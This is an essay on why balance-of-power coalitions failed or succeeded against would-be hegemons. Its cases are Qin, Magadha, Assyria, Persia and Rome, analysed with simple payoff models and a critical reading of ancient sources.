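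One likely reason for these alliances is the presence of rich sea powers at the edge of the continent. According to *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Britain's main aim in Europe was to stop any state or group of states from gaining enough of the continent's resources to challenge Britain at sea. It could therefore oppose a conqueror without wanting to dominate the continent itself, and the Channel gave it some protection if its allies lost. Britain could also choose where to fight. It fought Napoleon in Spain and Portugal, which were easier to reach by sea than by land, according to *By Land or by Sea*.

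If this explanation is right, it is hard to call the European system "autonomous". Much of the wealth that paid for Britain's wars in Europe came from trade with other continents, so Europe's balance may have depended partly on outside resources. A balance would then be less likely in a continental system that depended only on its own members. The ancient evidence is consistent with this, but the ancient systems differed from Europe in too many other ways to show that sea power was the cause.

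### Coalitions formed and hegemonies prevented

Even if states had formed a coalition against every would-be hegemon, that would not show that the coalitions stopped them. Five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed before the sixth won. All six count as evidence that states balance against the strongest power. As evidence that balancing works, they count as one success in six if each coalition is a separate case, but as one success in one if France's bid for hegemony is a single case.

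Every bid for hegemony in modern Europe failed, whether or not a coalition opposed it, which makes it hard to tell what difference coalitions made. Researchers need to look elsewhere for successful bids to compare. In Wilkinson's study of the Near East, timely coalitions were rare and single powers did rise, which fits the view that coalitions matter. But all seven of his cases are rises that succeeded, so they cannot show how many others coalitions prevented.

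A system in which states usually balance successfully can still end in hegemony. To use invented figures, suppose that a coalition forms against 80% of bids for hegemony and defeats three-quarters of those it opposes, and that half of the unopposed bids collapse for other reasons, such as bankruptcy or revolt. Then 30% of all bids succeed, 20% by defeating a coalition and 10% without facing one. If the system faces three such bids with independent outcomes, the probability that none succeeds is about 34%.

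## Why threatened states failed to combine against Qin and Magadha

The states of ancient China often stopped would-be conquerors. Hui describes how an alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE, and Qi's armies defeated Wei after Wei attacked Zhao in the 350s and Han in the 340s. Yet after Qin began its own attempt at conquest in 356 BCE, its rivals rarely fought it together, and by 221 BCE it had conquered them all.

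### Resistance as a collective good

The defeat of a would-be hegemon is a collective good, because it benefits even the states that did no fighting. Suppose three equally strong states face a stronger one, and any two of them can stop it by fighting together. Independence is worth 10 to each, and fighting costs 4. One state's payoff then depends on what the other two do:

| Other states that fight | This state fights | This state stays out |
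|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 10 |

Each state does best if the other two fight while it stays at home. It should also stay at home if it expects neither of them to fight, because it would lose 4 by fighting alone and save nothing. If all three governments expect the others to stay at home, none will fight, although any two of them would have gained by fighting together.

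A state that is willing to fight still has to trust its partner. If the third state is neutral and the partner will keep its promise with probability p, fighting is worth 10p − 4 on average, which is better than staying out when p is above 40%. If the conqueror offers land worth 3 in return for neutrality, the partner must be more than 70% reliable for fighting to be the better choice. A conqueror can therefore break up an alliance without winning a battle, either by making the allies doubt each other or by offering one of them more to stay neutral.

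If a conqueror becomes so strong that six states must all resist to stop it, none of them can leave the fighting to the others. But each state now depends on five partners. If the losses and gains from fighting are the same as before and the states decide independently, each should fight only if every partner is at least 83% likely to do so. Coalitions that form late therefore suffer less from buck-passing and more from the risk that a single defection will ruin them.

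### Qin's reforms and wars

Qin lay at the western edge of the system and was weak for most of its history. Between 656 and 357 BCE it started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers, and in the decades before its reforms it lost valuable land west of the Yellow River to Wei. Because of this record, other governments had some reason to believe Qin's rulers when they later said they were only restoring their state to its former rank.

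Qin's reforms began in 356 BCE and drew on methods that other states, especially Wei, had tried. According to Hui, Qin applied them more thoroughly than any other state. It removed the hereditary nobility from the administration and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that let officials reach individual households. It granted land to all registered men, then taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. It also introduced universal conscription, rewarded victorious soldiers with land, honours and servants, and punished deserters with torture or death.

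From 356 to 221 BCE, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of those 51. It dealt with the difficulty of fighting far from home by taking nearby territory first and using it as a base for the next campaign. This was cumulative conquest, which yields more usable power than it takes to win and hold the territory.

Those 51 wars met only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or dissolved five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise. The political scientist Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China* (2023), also lists eight coalitions but counts four as successful:

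| Date (BCE) | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failed (Yan and Chu sent no troops) |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Failed |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Failed |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Succeeded |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Succeeded |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Failed |

No coalition ever included all six of Qin's rivals, and about five of every six wars that Qin started met no allied response. When coalitions did fight, they won three or four times out of eight, so their rarity may have mattered more than their weakness in battle.

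### Quarrels among the targets

The six rivals often fought each other. Hui finds that 27 of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BCE were attacks by one of the six on another. She considers this an undercount because it omits wars between states that had already lost great-power status. Qin often invaded while its targets were fighting among themselves. In the model, a state that stays out gets nothing when resistance fails, but a real state could use the time to seize a neighbour's land.

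Qin's victories could also cause new quarrels among the other states. Qi Haixia explains that states that had ceded land to Qin often tried to make up the loss by taking land from another state, and that a state Qin had just beaten was an easy target. Yan, for example, attacked Zhao in 251 BCE, after Zhao had fought a long and ruinous war against Qin.

For a long time it was also unclear which state the others should fear most. Qi replaced Wei as the leading power in 341 BCE, and Qin did not catch up with Qi until 288. King Min of Qi was seizing territory and alarming his neighbours, and Yan wanted revenge for Qi's interference in its civil strife. In 284 BCE, Qin joined Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei in a war that nearly destroyed Qi.

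This balancing succeeded, but it also removed the strongest obstacle to Qin. From then on Qin was clearly the main threat, but most of the states that might have stopped it were already badly weakened. Qin had destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei in 293, and in 279 it took the western half of Chu.

Qi Haixia argues that these coalitions lacked a state like Britain, which held the alliances against Napoleon together and subsidised their members. The state of Qi was the most likely candidate. It was rich, lay on the edge of the system and had rescued both Zhao and Han from Wei. After 284 it stayed out of every coalition except the one with Wei in 274. But the comparison with Britain is limited, because Qi had no Channel to protect it from invasion, and its enemies invaded by land in 284.

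Another explanation in the same chapter is that Qin provoked less resistance because it observed a limit that Wei and Qi had broken. Other governments tolerated the seizure of a few cities from a major state but not the violent annexation of the whole state. Qin took territory piece by piece and did not try to annex a major rival all at once until late in its rise. This explanation fits the decisive wars against Wei and Qi, but it explains the results against Qin less well. The chapter classifies Qin as a violent annexer in two of the eight cases, and the coalition against it succeeded in one of them. Coalitions succeeded in three of the other six cases, so the success rate was one half either way, though with so few cases this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

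### False offers, bribes and separate peaces

Qin also worked to divide its opponents. Chinese strategists used the term *hezong* for an alliance of the weaker states against Qin and *lianheng* for the policy of breaking such alliances. Zhang Yi, a strategist who served Qin, told its king that the allies' plan was hopeless because "even blood brothers fight over money".

In 312 BCE, Chu and Qi were the two strongest states and were allied. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin then handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned campaigns against Qin and lost both, and Qi did not intervene. By the end of the war, Chu had lost 600 *li* of its own territory and two cities.

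Like a false offer, a separate peace could keep states from combining against Qin. Before its great invasion of Chu in 279 BCE, Qin asked Zhao for peace to avoid an attack from behind. Zhao agreed, although by then it had good reason to see Qin as the main danger. Qin attacked Zhao in 262. Zhao held out for two years under a capable commander, until Qin bribed high officials at Zhao's court to have him dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

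The details of these episodes may be unreliable, because they come largely from later histories and collections of speeches, whose writers enjoyed stories about clever ministers and foolish kings. Hui notes that historians disagree about whether the 600 *li* was a length or an area. The general pattern, that Qin usually fought its enemies one at a time, is much more secure than any single anecdote because it rests on the long record of wars.

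### Why copying Qin came too late

Chinese states did emulate one another, as Waltz expected. Qin had copied Wei, and all of Qin's six rivals adopted some of the same reforms. Zhao reorganised its army and created an independent cavalry in 307 BCE. But it used the new force to conquer Zhongshan, a medium-sized neighbour, and to expand in the north while Qin was attacking other states.

By the time Qin was clearly the greatest danger, every rival except Zhao had suffered severe defeats. Such defeats give a government more reason to reform but leave it less money, land and manpower to do it with. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers, so that the losers could not quickly rebuild. Han and Wei eventually gave up land without fighting in the hope of being left alone, which made Qin even stronger.

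Emulation also had a drawback, because the reforms that made a state harder to defeat could make it easier to absorb after a defeat. A ruler who builds a central administration can raise more troops, but he also creates offices, tax registers and chains of command that a conqueror can take over. Qin turned defeated states into prefectures and counties. Where power is scattered among local lords, as it was in most of early modern Europe, an invader has to win over or replace each of them.

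In 236 BCE, Qin switched from gradual expansion to rapid conquest. Its strategist Li Si warned King Zheng that the other states might recover and form another alliance if he delayed. Qin combined its campaigns with generous bribes. The remaining states fought alone, and some mobilised women and teenagers. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. King Zheng took the title of First Emperor, though his dynasty collapsed within two decades.

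### Reforms that strengthen states and expedients that weaken them

Hui generalizes from the Chinese case to explain why some bids for hegemony succeed. A ruler who needs a bigger army can enlarge the state's own administration through "self-strengthening reforms", such as conscripting the state's own people, collecting taxes directly and promoting officials on merit. Or the ruler can buy what is missing from private suppliers through "self-weakening expedients", such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing from financiers, letting private contractors collect taxes and selling public offices.

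Both methods can field an army by next year. The expedients are often easier at first, but lenders take future revenue as security, office-holders keep part of the taxes, and unpaid mercenaries mutiny. They are also hard to reverse, because a ruler must repay the loans and compensate the people who bought offices. Waltz's term "internal balancing" covers both methods and implies that their purpose is defence. Hui argues that a reformed state can use its new strength to attack.

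The argument is that early Chinese contenders mostly chose reform, which made conquest profitable and forced their rivals to reform too. In Europe, the French and Habsburg monarchies relied on expedients that left both short of money, so neither could defeat the other decisively. Brandenburg-Prussia later rose from weakness to great-power status through administrative reform, much as Qin had.

*The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, Castro's review of Hui's 2005 book on the same comparison, objects that power is relative. If every state in a system reforms, none gains on the others, so a system of strong states should be no easier to conquer than a system of weak ones. It might even be harder, since weak states are easier to defeat. Hui's account could be defended in two ways. Qin reformed more completely than its rivals, which gave it an advantage over them. A strong administration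 also helps a conqueror keep what it wins, so reform throughout a system can make conquest more lasting even if it does not make victory more likely. The second defense seems plausible, but a comparison of two systems cannot establish it.

Castro also suspects that scholars argue in a circle, calling a state self-strengthened because it came to dominate and then saying it dominated because it was self-strengthened. The dates partly answer this objection, since conscription and direct taxation can be identified before the winner is known, and Qin began its reforms 68 years before it caught up with Qi. A harder problem is that reform may be neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. Castro suggests that Philip's Macedonia may have dominated without such reforms, and points out that no reform would have let the Swiss cantons dominate Europe.

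Qi Haixia reports a different criticism from the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who thinks that the early Chinese kingdoms also took self-defeating measures and doubts that Europe's expedients weakened its states. If Zhao is right about the early kingdoms, the two systems did not start out as differently as Hui's explanation requires. Hui's theory is more convincing as an account of how Qin gained on its rivals than as a complete explanation of why China and Europe diverged.

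### Magadha and the Vajjians

Magadha, a kingdom south of the Ganges in what is now Bihar, may also have defeated its opponents by dividing them. Its expansion culminated in the conquest of most of India under Ashoka in the third century BCE. *Ancient Kosala and Magadha* treats this conquest and the spread of Buddhism as products of one society. About two centuries before Ashoka, King Ajatashatru of Magadha had fought the Vajjian confederacy north of the river.

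The Vajjians were a *sangha*, a state ruled by an assembly of leading men rather than a single king. The Wire's *What Were the Ganas and Sanghas of Ancient India Like* places most such states in or near the Himalayan foothills and the major kingdoms on the fertile plains of the Ganges, so Magadha may have entered the war with more resources. But the confederacy's members had a regular way of deciding on war together, which Qin's enemies rarely achieved.

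The Mahaparinibbana Sutta, a Buddhist scripture, begins with Ajatashatru planning to attack the Vajjians and sending his minister Vassakara to consult the Buddha. The Buddha replies that the Vajjians will prosper as long as they meet often and act in harmony. Vassakara concludes that the king cannot defeat them by force alone and will have to win them over or set them against each other. In a commentary written roughly a thousand years after the events, Vassakara pretends to fall out with the king, takes refuge with the Vajjians and spends three years spreading suspicion among their leaders. When Magadha's army arrives, they refuse to assemble and fight.

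In Jain tradition, the Vajjians fight a great war alongside many allies, including the neighbouring Mallas, and Ajatashatru wins with the help of new weapons, among them an engine that hurls stones. The coalition in this account forms but is defeated by military strength, whereas in the Buddhist commentary Magadha wins by strategy and the confederacy breaks up before the battle.

Historians have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Both traditions had religious reasons for telling the story, and the date of the war is uncertain by decades. Ashoka's inscriptions, the earliest substantial ones in India, come about two centuries later. The classic Brahmanical works on politics don't help much either. *Ancient India and Democracy* notes that they make monarchy look like the normal form of state, and that for a long time only Greek and Roman writers gave modern scholars any hint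 of alternatives. The Vajjian case shows that ancient Indian writers understood how a ruler could divide an alliance, but it is weak evidence that Ajatashatru won that way.

### Whether the coalitions could have held

By 257 BCE, well before its final campaigns, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui estimates that the other six states combined could no longer match its strength. By Fiammenghi's reasoning, no coalition could have beaten Qin after that.

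Ten years later, in 247 BCE, a coalition of Wei, Chu, Han, Yan and Zhao defeated Qin even without Qi's help and drove the Qin army back to the Yellow River. It was the only anti-Qin alliance with a unified command, under a general from Wei. Qin responded by bribing officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only at that point.

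The same five states tried again in 241 BCE without that general and failed. This is about as close as the Chinese record comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that leadership made a large difference. It isn't conclusive, because Qin had had six more years to grow and the allies may have been weaker or less committed.

Even so, deception probably explains the collapse of particular coalitions better than the general lack of resistance. Yan had its own reasons for attacking Zhao, as Zhao did for using its new cavalry against Zhongshan, so Qin did not need to trick or persuade them. The tricks also exploited existing weaknesses. A rumour could get Wei's general dismissed because kings feared successful commanders, and an offer of land could separate Chu from Qi because Chu valued the land more than the alliance.

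Without bribery the allies of 247 might have pushed Qin back further and kept several states independent for another generation. They would still have had to stay united through repeated wars, whereas Qin could lose a campaign, withdraw to its western territory and try again. Qin survived every defeat by a coalition, but Zhao never fully recovered from losing its army in 260.

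## How Assyria and Persia turned conquest into further power

Qin could survive lost campaigns because the land it had already taken kept supplying grain and conscripts. Assyria and Persia also used the resources of conquered land to fight further wars, and over longer distances. Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, began expanding again around 900 BCE, and by the 660s its armies had reached Thebes in southern Egypt. Persia, a minor kingdom in south-western Iran, took over most of the Near East between 550 and 525 BCE. But Assyrian kings won battles for more than a century before their victories produced lasting control, so success in war does not by itself explain how these empires grew.

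### When conquest pays

A conquered territory brings in plunder once, then taxes, labour and soldiers for as long as the conqueror holds it. In return the conqueror pays for garrisons and officials, and now and then for an army to put down a revolt. Suppose the territory produces a surplus R each year beyond what its people need to live on, and a share s of it reaches the conqueror. Garrisons and officials cost G a year, the chance of a revolt in any year is p, and suppressing one costs K. On average, holding the territory adds to the conqueror's power if

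sR > G + pK

Administration changes most of these terms. A conqueror can leave the local king in place and demand tribute, or replace him with a governor. With invented figures for one territory, the results might look like this:

| | Local king pays tribute | Governor rules a province |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly surplus | 100 | 100 |
| Amount reaching the conqueror | 10 | 30 |
| Garrisons and officials | 0 | 12 |
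| Average yearly cost of revolts | 7.5 (a 25% chance of losing 30) | 5 (a 10% chance of losing 50) |
| Net yearly gain | 2.5 | 13 |
| Years to repay a war that cost 40 | 16 | About 3 |

The governor costs more, but he collects more and can stop most revolts early. The conqueror recovers the cost of the war in about three years and can spend the surplus on the next one. But if the province is so remote that garrisons and revolts cost twice as much, the conqueror loses 4 a year by holding it.

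Kaufman and colleagues expect empires to grow larger and last longer when their rulers find better ways to govern, and when people and messages can travel faster. They also expect a balance of power to be easier to overturn where conquerors can use the resources they capture. Scholars still dispute whether conquests in modern economies yield more than they cost to maintain. Peter Liberman, for example, argues that they do, while Stephen Brooks argues that they now do not. Some ancient empires were also much better than others at turning territory into power.

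The inequality leaves out rivals. Land that only breaks even may still be worth taking if it used to feed an enemy's army. The inequality also treats revolts as separate events, but subjects often revolted together when a king died, and the main army could only be in one place.

### The coalition at Qarqar

Assyrian kings of the tenth and early ninth centuries BCE presented their wars as the recovery of land their ancestors had lost, much as Qin's rulers did later. They appointed governors close to home, but farther west they usually collected tribute and withdrew, so these campaigns can be seen as raids rather than a bid for hegemony. Grayson (2004), writing on the western policy of Shalmaneser III (858–824), finds it hard to believe that such a disciplined and well-informed state had no long-range plans. This is an inference from the character of the state, but Shalmaneser's repeated returns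 to Syria support it.

In 853 BCE Shalmaneser fought a league of Syrian and neighbouring rulers at Qarqar, on the river Orontes. According to his own monument, Damascus sent 20,000 infantry, Israel and Hamath, in central Syria, sent 10,000 each, and an Arab leader brought 1,000 camels. The inscription refers to twelve kings but lists only eleven. It also gives Israel 2,000 chariots, more than any other ally, a figure many historians think is a scribe's mistake.

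On the monument, Shalmaneser claims 14,000 enemy dead, while his other inscriptions give 20,500, 25,000 and 29,000. *Afflictions of Assyria against Israel*, a chart that accompanies the English Standard Version of the Bible, states as fact that the coalition defeated him. No allied account survives, so historians have to judge the result by what happened next. Shalmaneser spent the following years fighting elsewhere, and the coalition met him three more times by 845. He probably did not win decisively at Qarqar, but this doesn't show that he lost. The list of allies is more reliable than the casualty figures, because a boastful king might exaggerate the size of the army against him but had little reason to invent a role for Ahab of Israel.

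According to Kaufman and colleagues, the historians Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight denied that the ancient world had a balance-of-power system, because nobody then had the idea of one. Aissaoui (2026), in *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, replies that the practice came before the concept, and that Near Eastern rulers were already balancing in the second millennium BCE. The Qarqar league supports this view as far as behaviour goes, since Damascus and its neighbours kept fighting together despite their own quarrels.

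The league ended when its members changed rulers. Hazael seized the throne of Damascus and Jehu that of Israel, and when Shalmaneser came back in 841, Damascus fought alone. Shalmaneser had only needed to keep attacking until the allies fell out. Kaufman and colleagues think coalitions of small states tend to break up over time when they face an empire larger than any of them, because an alliance combines armies without making any member stronger.

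But he gained little that lasted. Civil war broke out in Assyria in the 820s, and for much of the next eighty years powerful governors ran their provinces almost as private kingdoms. Tribute came in only when a king marched west. Some rulers who paid tribute also benefited from Assyrian campaigns. Adad-nirari III (811–783) took tribute from Jehoash of Israel, but his attacks on Damascus let Jehoash recover towns that Damascus had taken from Israel.

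### Provinces in place of tributaries

Tiglath-pileser III took the Assyrian throne in 745 BCE after a revolt. He annexed Syrian kingdoms that earlier kings had only taxed, and he divided large provinces into smaller ones so that no governor controlled enough land to defy him. Many governors were eunuchs, who could not found dynasties. Relays of riders carried letters between the provinces and the court, so the king learned of trouble sooner. Historians disagree about how much of this he introduced, since some practices were older and his successors extended others.

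Kaufman and colleagues point out that powerful people who stand to lose from such reforms usually resist them. In Assyria those people were the great governors. A king who had come to power through a revolt may have found it easier to act against them, though the sources contain little about how he did it.

Israel passed through each stage of Assyrian control within about twenty years. King Menahem paid tribute in 738. In 732, after Israel had joined Damascus against Assyria, Tiglath-pileser annexed much of the country and accepted a new king, Hoshea, over the rest. Hoshea later stopped paying, and by 720 Assyria had made the rest a province too.

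Sargon II (721–705) claimed to have deported 27,290 people from Samaria, the Israelite capital, and to have added a force of its chariots to his own army. One of his inscriptions gives the number of chariots as 50, another as 200. Administrative lists from the Assyrian city of Kalhu, which were not written as propaganda, name Samarian chariot officers in Assyrian service, so the basic claim about the chariots is sound.

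Deportation lowered the chance of revolt because it separated people from their leaders and put them among strangers who depended on Assyrian protection. It also supplied farmers and craftsmen to places that lacked them. Families often travelled together, since the authorities wanted settlers who would stay and work. The province they had left produced less until other deportees arrived.

Rivals copied Assyria. Urartu adopted cuneiform writing and Assyrian royal titles, and it governed through provinces. It stayed independent, but it could not stop Assyria from taking Syria.

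### Babylonia, Elam and Egypt

Babylonia was rich enough to be Assyria's most valuable possession, but for long periods it was probably also the hardest to control. Assyrian kings respected its ancient cities and temples and hesitated to treat it as an ordinary province. Tiglath-pileser took the Babylonian throne himself in 729. Sennacherib (704–681) gave the throne first to a Babylonian and then to his own son, whom the Elamites carried off in 694. In 689 he sacked Babylon. His successor Esarhaddon rebuilt the city and left Babylonia to one son, Shamash-shum-ukin, and Assyria to another, Ashurbanipal. In 652 Shamash-shum-ukin revolted against his brother. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people attached to a local identity resist empires more fiercely than others do, and Babylonia fits this well.

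Babylonia also had a strong neighbour in Elam, which repeatedly sent troops to help Babylonian rebels and could recover in its own territory after a defeat. Without Elam, many of these revolts would probably have been easier to suppress.

In 720, Elam fought Sargon at Der on behalf of Merodach-baladan, a leader of the Chaldaean tribes of southern Babylonia who had made himself king of Babylon. Three accounts of the battle survive. Sargon and Merodach-baladan each claimed victory, but the Babylonian Chronicle, a terse year-by-year record, reports that the Elamites defeated Sargon and that Merodach-baladan arrived too late to fight. The Chronicle is the most believable of the three, partly because it is unflattering to Babylon's own king, and Sargon did not retake Babylon until 710.

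Sargon's text describes a coalition that failed and Merodach-baladan's describes a Babylonian victory, though both correctly show Babylon and Elam as allies. Royal inscriptions are often good evidence of who fought whom but poor evidence of who won. They can also be vague about who belonged to a coalition. Ashurbanipal accused his brother of stirring up the kings of Gutium, Amurru and Meluhha, but these were archaic names for broad regions to the east, west and south, so the accusation doesn't establish that any particular state sent soldiers. Failed negotiations usually left no record.

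Distance weakened Assyria's hold on Egypt. Esarhaddon captured Memphis in 671, but the Kushite pharaoh Taharqa soon returned, and Ashurbanipal had to reconquer the country, sacking Thebes in the process. Assyria governed through local princes because it could not spare enough of its own men. One of those princes, Psamtik of Sais, had reunited Egypt under his own rule by about 656, and Ashurbanipal let him keep it.

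### Who fought together

| Date (BCE) | States that fought together | States that paid or helped Assyria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 853–845 | Damascus, Hamath, Israel and smaller allies | Carchemish and other kingdoms in northern Syria | Delayed Assyria |
| 743–732 | Urartu and Arpad, then Damascus and Israel | Judah | Assyria annexed Arpad and Damascus |
| 720 | Babylon and Elam in the east, Hamath and other rebels in the west | None clearly recorded | Assyria lost Babylon for ten years but kept Syria |
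| 705–689 | Babylon and Elam in the east, Judah, Egypt and others in the west | Moab, Edom, Arvad and others | Assyria sacked Babylon and took tribute from Judah |
| 652–648 | Babylon, Elam and some Arab tribes | None clearly recorded | Assyria retook Babylon |
| 616–609 | Babylon and the Medes | Egypt | Assyria fell |

The pattern partly supports the expectation that neighbours resist first. Babylonia and Elam bordered Assyria and fought it repeatedly, while Egypt did little until Assyrian armies came close. A state's strength predicts resistance less well than its proximity. Urartu was one of Assyria's most powerful rivals, but it did not combine with Babylon or Elam, and small states such as Judah fought in some years and paid tribute in others. In 734 Judah's king asked Assyria for help because Damascus and Israel were attacking him, which was a more urgent threat than the potential hegemon.

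In 720 and after 705, Assyria faced enemies in both east and west. A biblical story has Merodach-baladan sending envoys to Hezekiah of Judah, but there is little other evidence that the eastern and western enemies planned together. They may not have needed to, because when a succession was disputed or a king died, everyone could see at once that Assyria was distracted. Rebels could therefore act at the same time without an alliance, but since none had promised to help the others, Assyria could deal with them in turn.

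### The fall of Assyria

Ashurbanipal captured Babylon in 648 and sacked Susa, the Elamite capital, soon afterwards. Assyria had beaten its most persistent enemies, yet it collapsed within forty years. The reasons are obscure because the records for the critical period are poor. Oates (2008), in *The fall of Assyria (635–609 B.C.)*, notes that Ashurbanipal's reign is in some respects the best documented of any late Assyrian king's, but that historians know very little about his final years. Two of his sons ruled after him, followed by Ashur-uballit II, whose parentage is unknown.

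Nabopolassar took the Babylonian throne in 626, while Assyria's ruling house was divided. By 616 he had driven the Assyrians out of Babylonia and was advancing up the Euphrates. The Medes, a people of western Iran, captured the old Assyrian capital, Ashur, in 614. According to the Babylonian Chronicle, Nabopolassar reached the city after the battle and allied with the Median king there. Together they took Nineveh in 612, and an Egyptian army failed to save the last Assyrian king in 609.

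The one coalition that destroyed Assyria formed when Assyria was already losing. This timing fits the prediction that resistance grows as a hegemon weakens, but the alliance cannot explain the earlier decline. Civil war is a more likely cause. A larger empire gave rival princes more to fight over, and while they fought, the army was not available to keep the provinces obedient.

Assyria had sacked Thebes within living memory, but by 616 Egypt was fighting on Assyria's side, presumably because it now feared Babylon more. If so, Egypt was balancing against Babylon, and it was right to do so. Babylon took over most of Assyria's western territory and expelled Egypt from Syria in 605.

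### How Persia held its conquests

Four main powers divided the Near East when Cyrus became king of Persia around 559: Media, Lydia in western Anatolia, Babylonia and Egypt. Cyrus defeated Media in 550. A few years later he defeated Lydia before its king, Croesus, could assemble his allies, and in 539 he defeated Babylonia. His son Cambyses conquered Egypt in 525.

Cyrus took over kingdoms that already had treasuries and tax offices. As in China, a central administration was useful to whoever captured it. He also benefited from divisions inside the kingdoms he attacked. According to Babylonian records, the Median army mutinied and handed its king to him, and Persian troops won a battle north of Babylon, then entered the city without a fight. The Babylonian king, Nabonidus, had offended the priests of Marduk, the city's chief god. Cyrus presented himself as Marduk's choice in an inscription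 that is as much propaganda as anything from Assyria. Dated contracts are better evidence of continuity, and show Babylonian families doing business under Cyrus much as before.

In Egypt, an official named Udjahorresnet helped the Persians win acceptance. He had commanded ships for the last pharaohs before the conquest. Under Cambyses he became chief physician and composed the king's Egyptian royal name. He says he also persuaded Cambyses to clear foreigners out of the temple of the goddess Neith at Sais. Aissaoui describes him as a mediator who accommodated the conquest, and uses his career to test ideas such as bandwagoning and soft power.

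Udjahorresnet had obvious reasons to make his collaboration look patriotic. The Greek historian Herodotus tells a different story, in which a deranged Cambyses fatally wounds the sacred Apis bull, but an Egyptian epitaph from 524 records that Cambyses gave an Apis bull a proper burial. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the epitaph is much closer to the events.

Working with local elites reduced the cost of holding territory, though the elites kept some of the revenue. In an invented example, a remote province yields 30 a year and costs 34 to hold, so it runs at a loss. If local officials keep a third of the revenue but garrisons and revolts then cost only 16, the conqueror gains 4 a year.

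A governor called a satrap ran each of the empire's large provinces, or satrapies. According to Herodotus, Cyrus and Cambyses took gifts, which Darius I (522–486) replaced with fixed payments. Herodotus lists twenty tax districts that together owed the equivalent of 14,560 talents of silver a year, a talent being about 26 kilograms. Babylonia owed the most silver, 1,000 talents. Egypt owed 700 and also supplied grain for the Persian garrison at Memphis, which kept the Egyptians subject. The figures may not be exact, and Darius's own lists of subject peoples don't match the twenty districts.

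These arrangements didn't prevent revolts. When Darius seized the throne in 522, Babylonia, Elam, Media and several other regions rose within months. He claimed in his inscription at Behistun to have fought nineteen battles and captured nine kings in a single year. Most of the rebels wanted to restore their own kingdoms, and there is little sign that they fought as one alliance. Darius beat them separately and kept the empire together.

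### Why Persia failed in Greece

Athens supported a revolt by Greek cities under Persian rule in the 490s, and Darius sent a seaborne force that lost to the Athenians at Marathon in 490. Herodotus says Darius was preparing a larger invasion when Egypt revolted in 486. Darius died soon afterwards, and his son Xerxes had to recover Egypt before he could turn to Greece. The delay mattered greatly because in about 483 Athens found a rich vein of silver and spent the proceeds on warships.

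Herodotus reports that Themistocles proposed the fleet to fight the nearby island of Aegina. Thucydides adds that Athens was expecting the Persians. Only the second motive counts as balancing under Kaufman and colleagues' definition, but the ships were equally useful whatever the motive. By Herodotus's count, Athens supplied 180 of the 378 Greek warships at Salamis in 480.

Richard Little's chapter on Persia and Greece identifies the Hellespont and the Aegean as important barriers. Xerxes still bridged the Hellespont with boats and reached Athens in about three months. But a large army so far from home depended on ships for supplies and protection, and storms destroyed many of the ships on the way. After losing the sea battle at Salamis, Xerxes went home and left his general Mardonius to continue with part of the army.

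The Greek coalition was small. The victory monument at Delphi lists 31 of the several hundred Greek states. Thebes and much of northern Greece joined Persia, Argos stayed neutral, and Syracuse, which had one of the strongest Greek forces, sent no help. But the allies cooperated in ways that Qin's enemies rarely did. Athens and Aegina made peace, and Athens accepted Spartan command even at sea, where it had far more ships than Sparta.

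Mardonius also tried to divide the Greeks. He offered Athens self-government and more land if it changed sides, and the Thebans advised him to send money to leading men in the other cities. Athens refused, then got Sparta to march north by threatening to accept after all. The allies defeated Mardonius at Plataea in 479. Kaufman and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney's argument that small republics can protect themselves through stable confederations. The Greek alliance worked for two years, but it depended on Athens turning down terms that many governments would have accepted.

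Nearly all of this detail comes from Herodotus, who wrote about fifty years later, when Athens and Sparta were enemies and each wanted credit for the victory. He puts Xerxes's whole expedition at more than five million people, which is impossible. His account of who joined is more reliable because the monument at Delphi confirms most of it. His account of the private bargaining is much less certain, and no Persian narrative exists to compare with it.

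It is also unclear whether Persia's defeat in Greece counts as a failed bid for hegemony. Persia already dominated most of the Near East, and Greece would have been a poor and distant addition. The defeat ended Persia's control of the Aegean and encouraged its Greek subjects to revolt. But Persia still held Babylonia and Egypt, which together owed 1,700 talents of silver a year according to Herodotus's list.

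## Outside powers that restored a balance or took over the system

The Greek allies had appealed in vain to Gelon, the ruler of Syracuse, for help against Xerxes. In 201 BCE, four Greek states asked Rome for help against the kings of Macedon and Syria, and Rome intervened. It defeated both kings, and by 168 BCE it was giving orders across the eastern Mediterranean, including to the states that had asked for its help.

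A threatened state can invite in a power from beyond the system, as these Greeks did. A conqueror can also draw one in by expanding until it borders peoples who had previously ignored it. Kaufman and colleagues list new powers as one of the things that help preserve a balance, but they think such expansion may only create obstacles to further conquest. For example, Parthia and the larger German tribes stopped Rome's advance, but Gaul and Greece remained under Roman rule. Inviting in a distant power is risky for a different reason, which is that distance makes a state look less threatening. Governments may side with a strong power far away against a slightly weaker neighbour, and so help the real contender for hegemony remove its main rival.

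### How strong a rescuer can safely be

Let C be the conqueror's strength, T the combined strength of the states resisting it, and N the strength that the newcomer can use in the region. As a rough rule, the coalition can win only if T + N is greater than C. Afterwards, the local states can hold off the newcomer only if N is less than T′ + C′, the strength that the war has left to them and to the conqueror. The newcomer therefore restores a balance if

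C − T < N < T′ + C′

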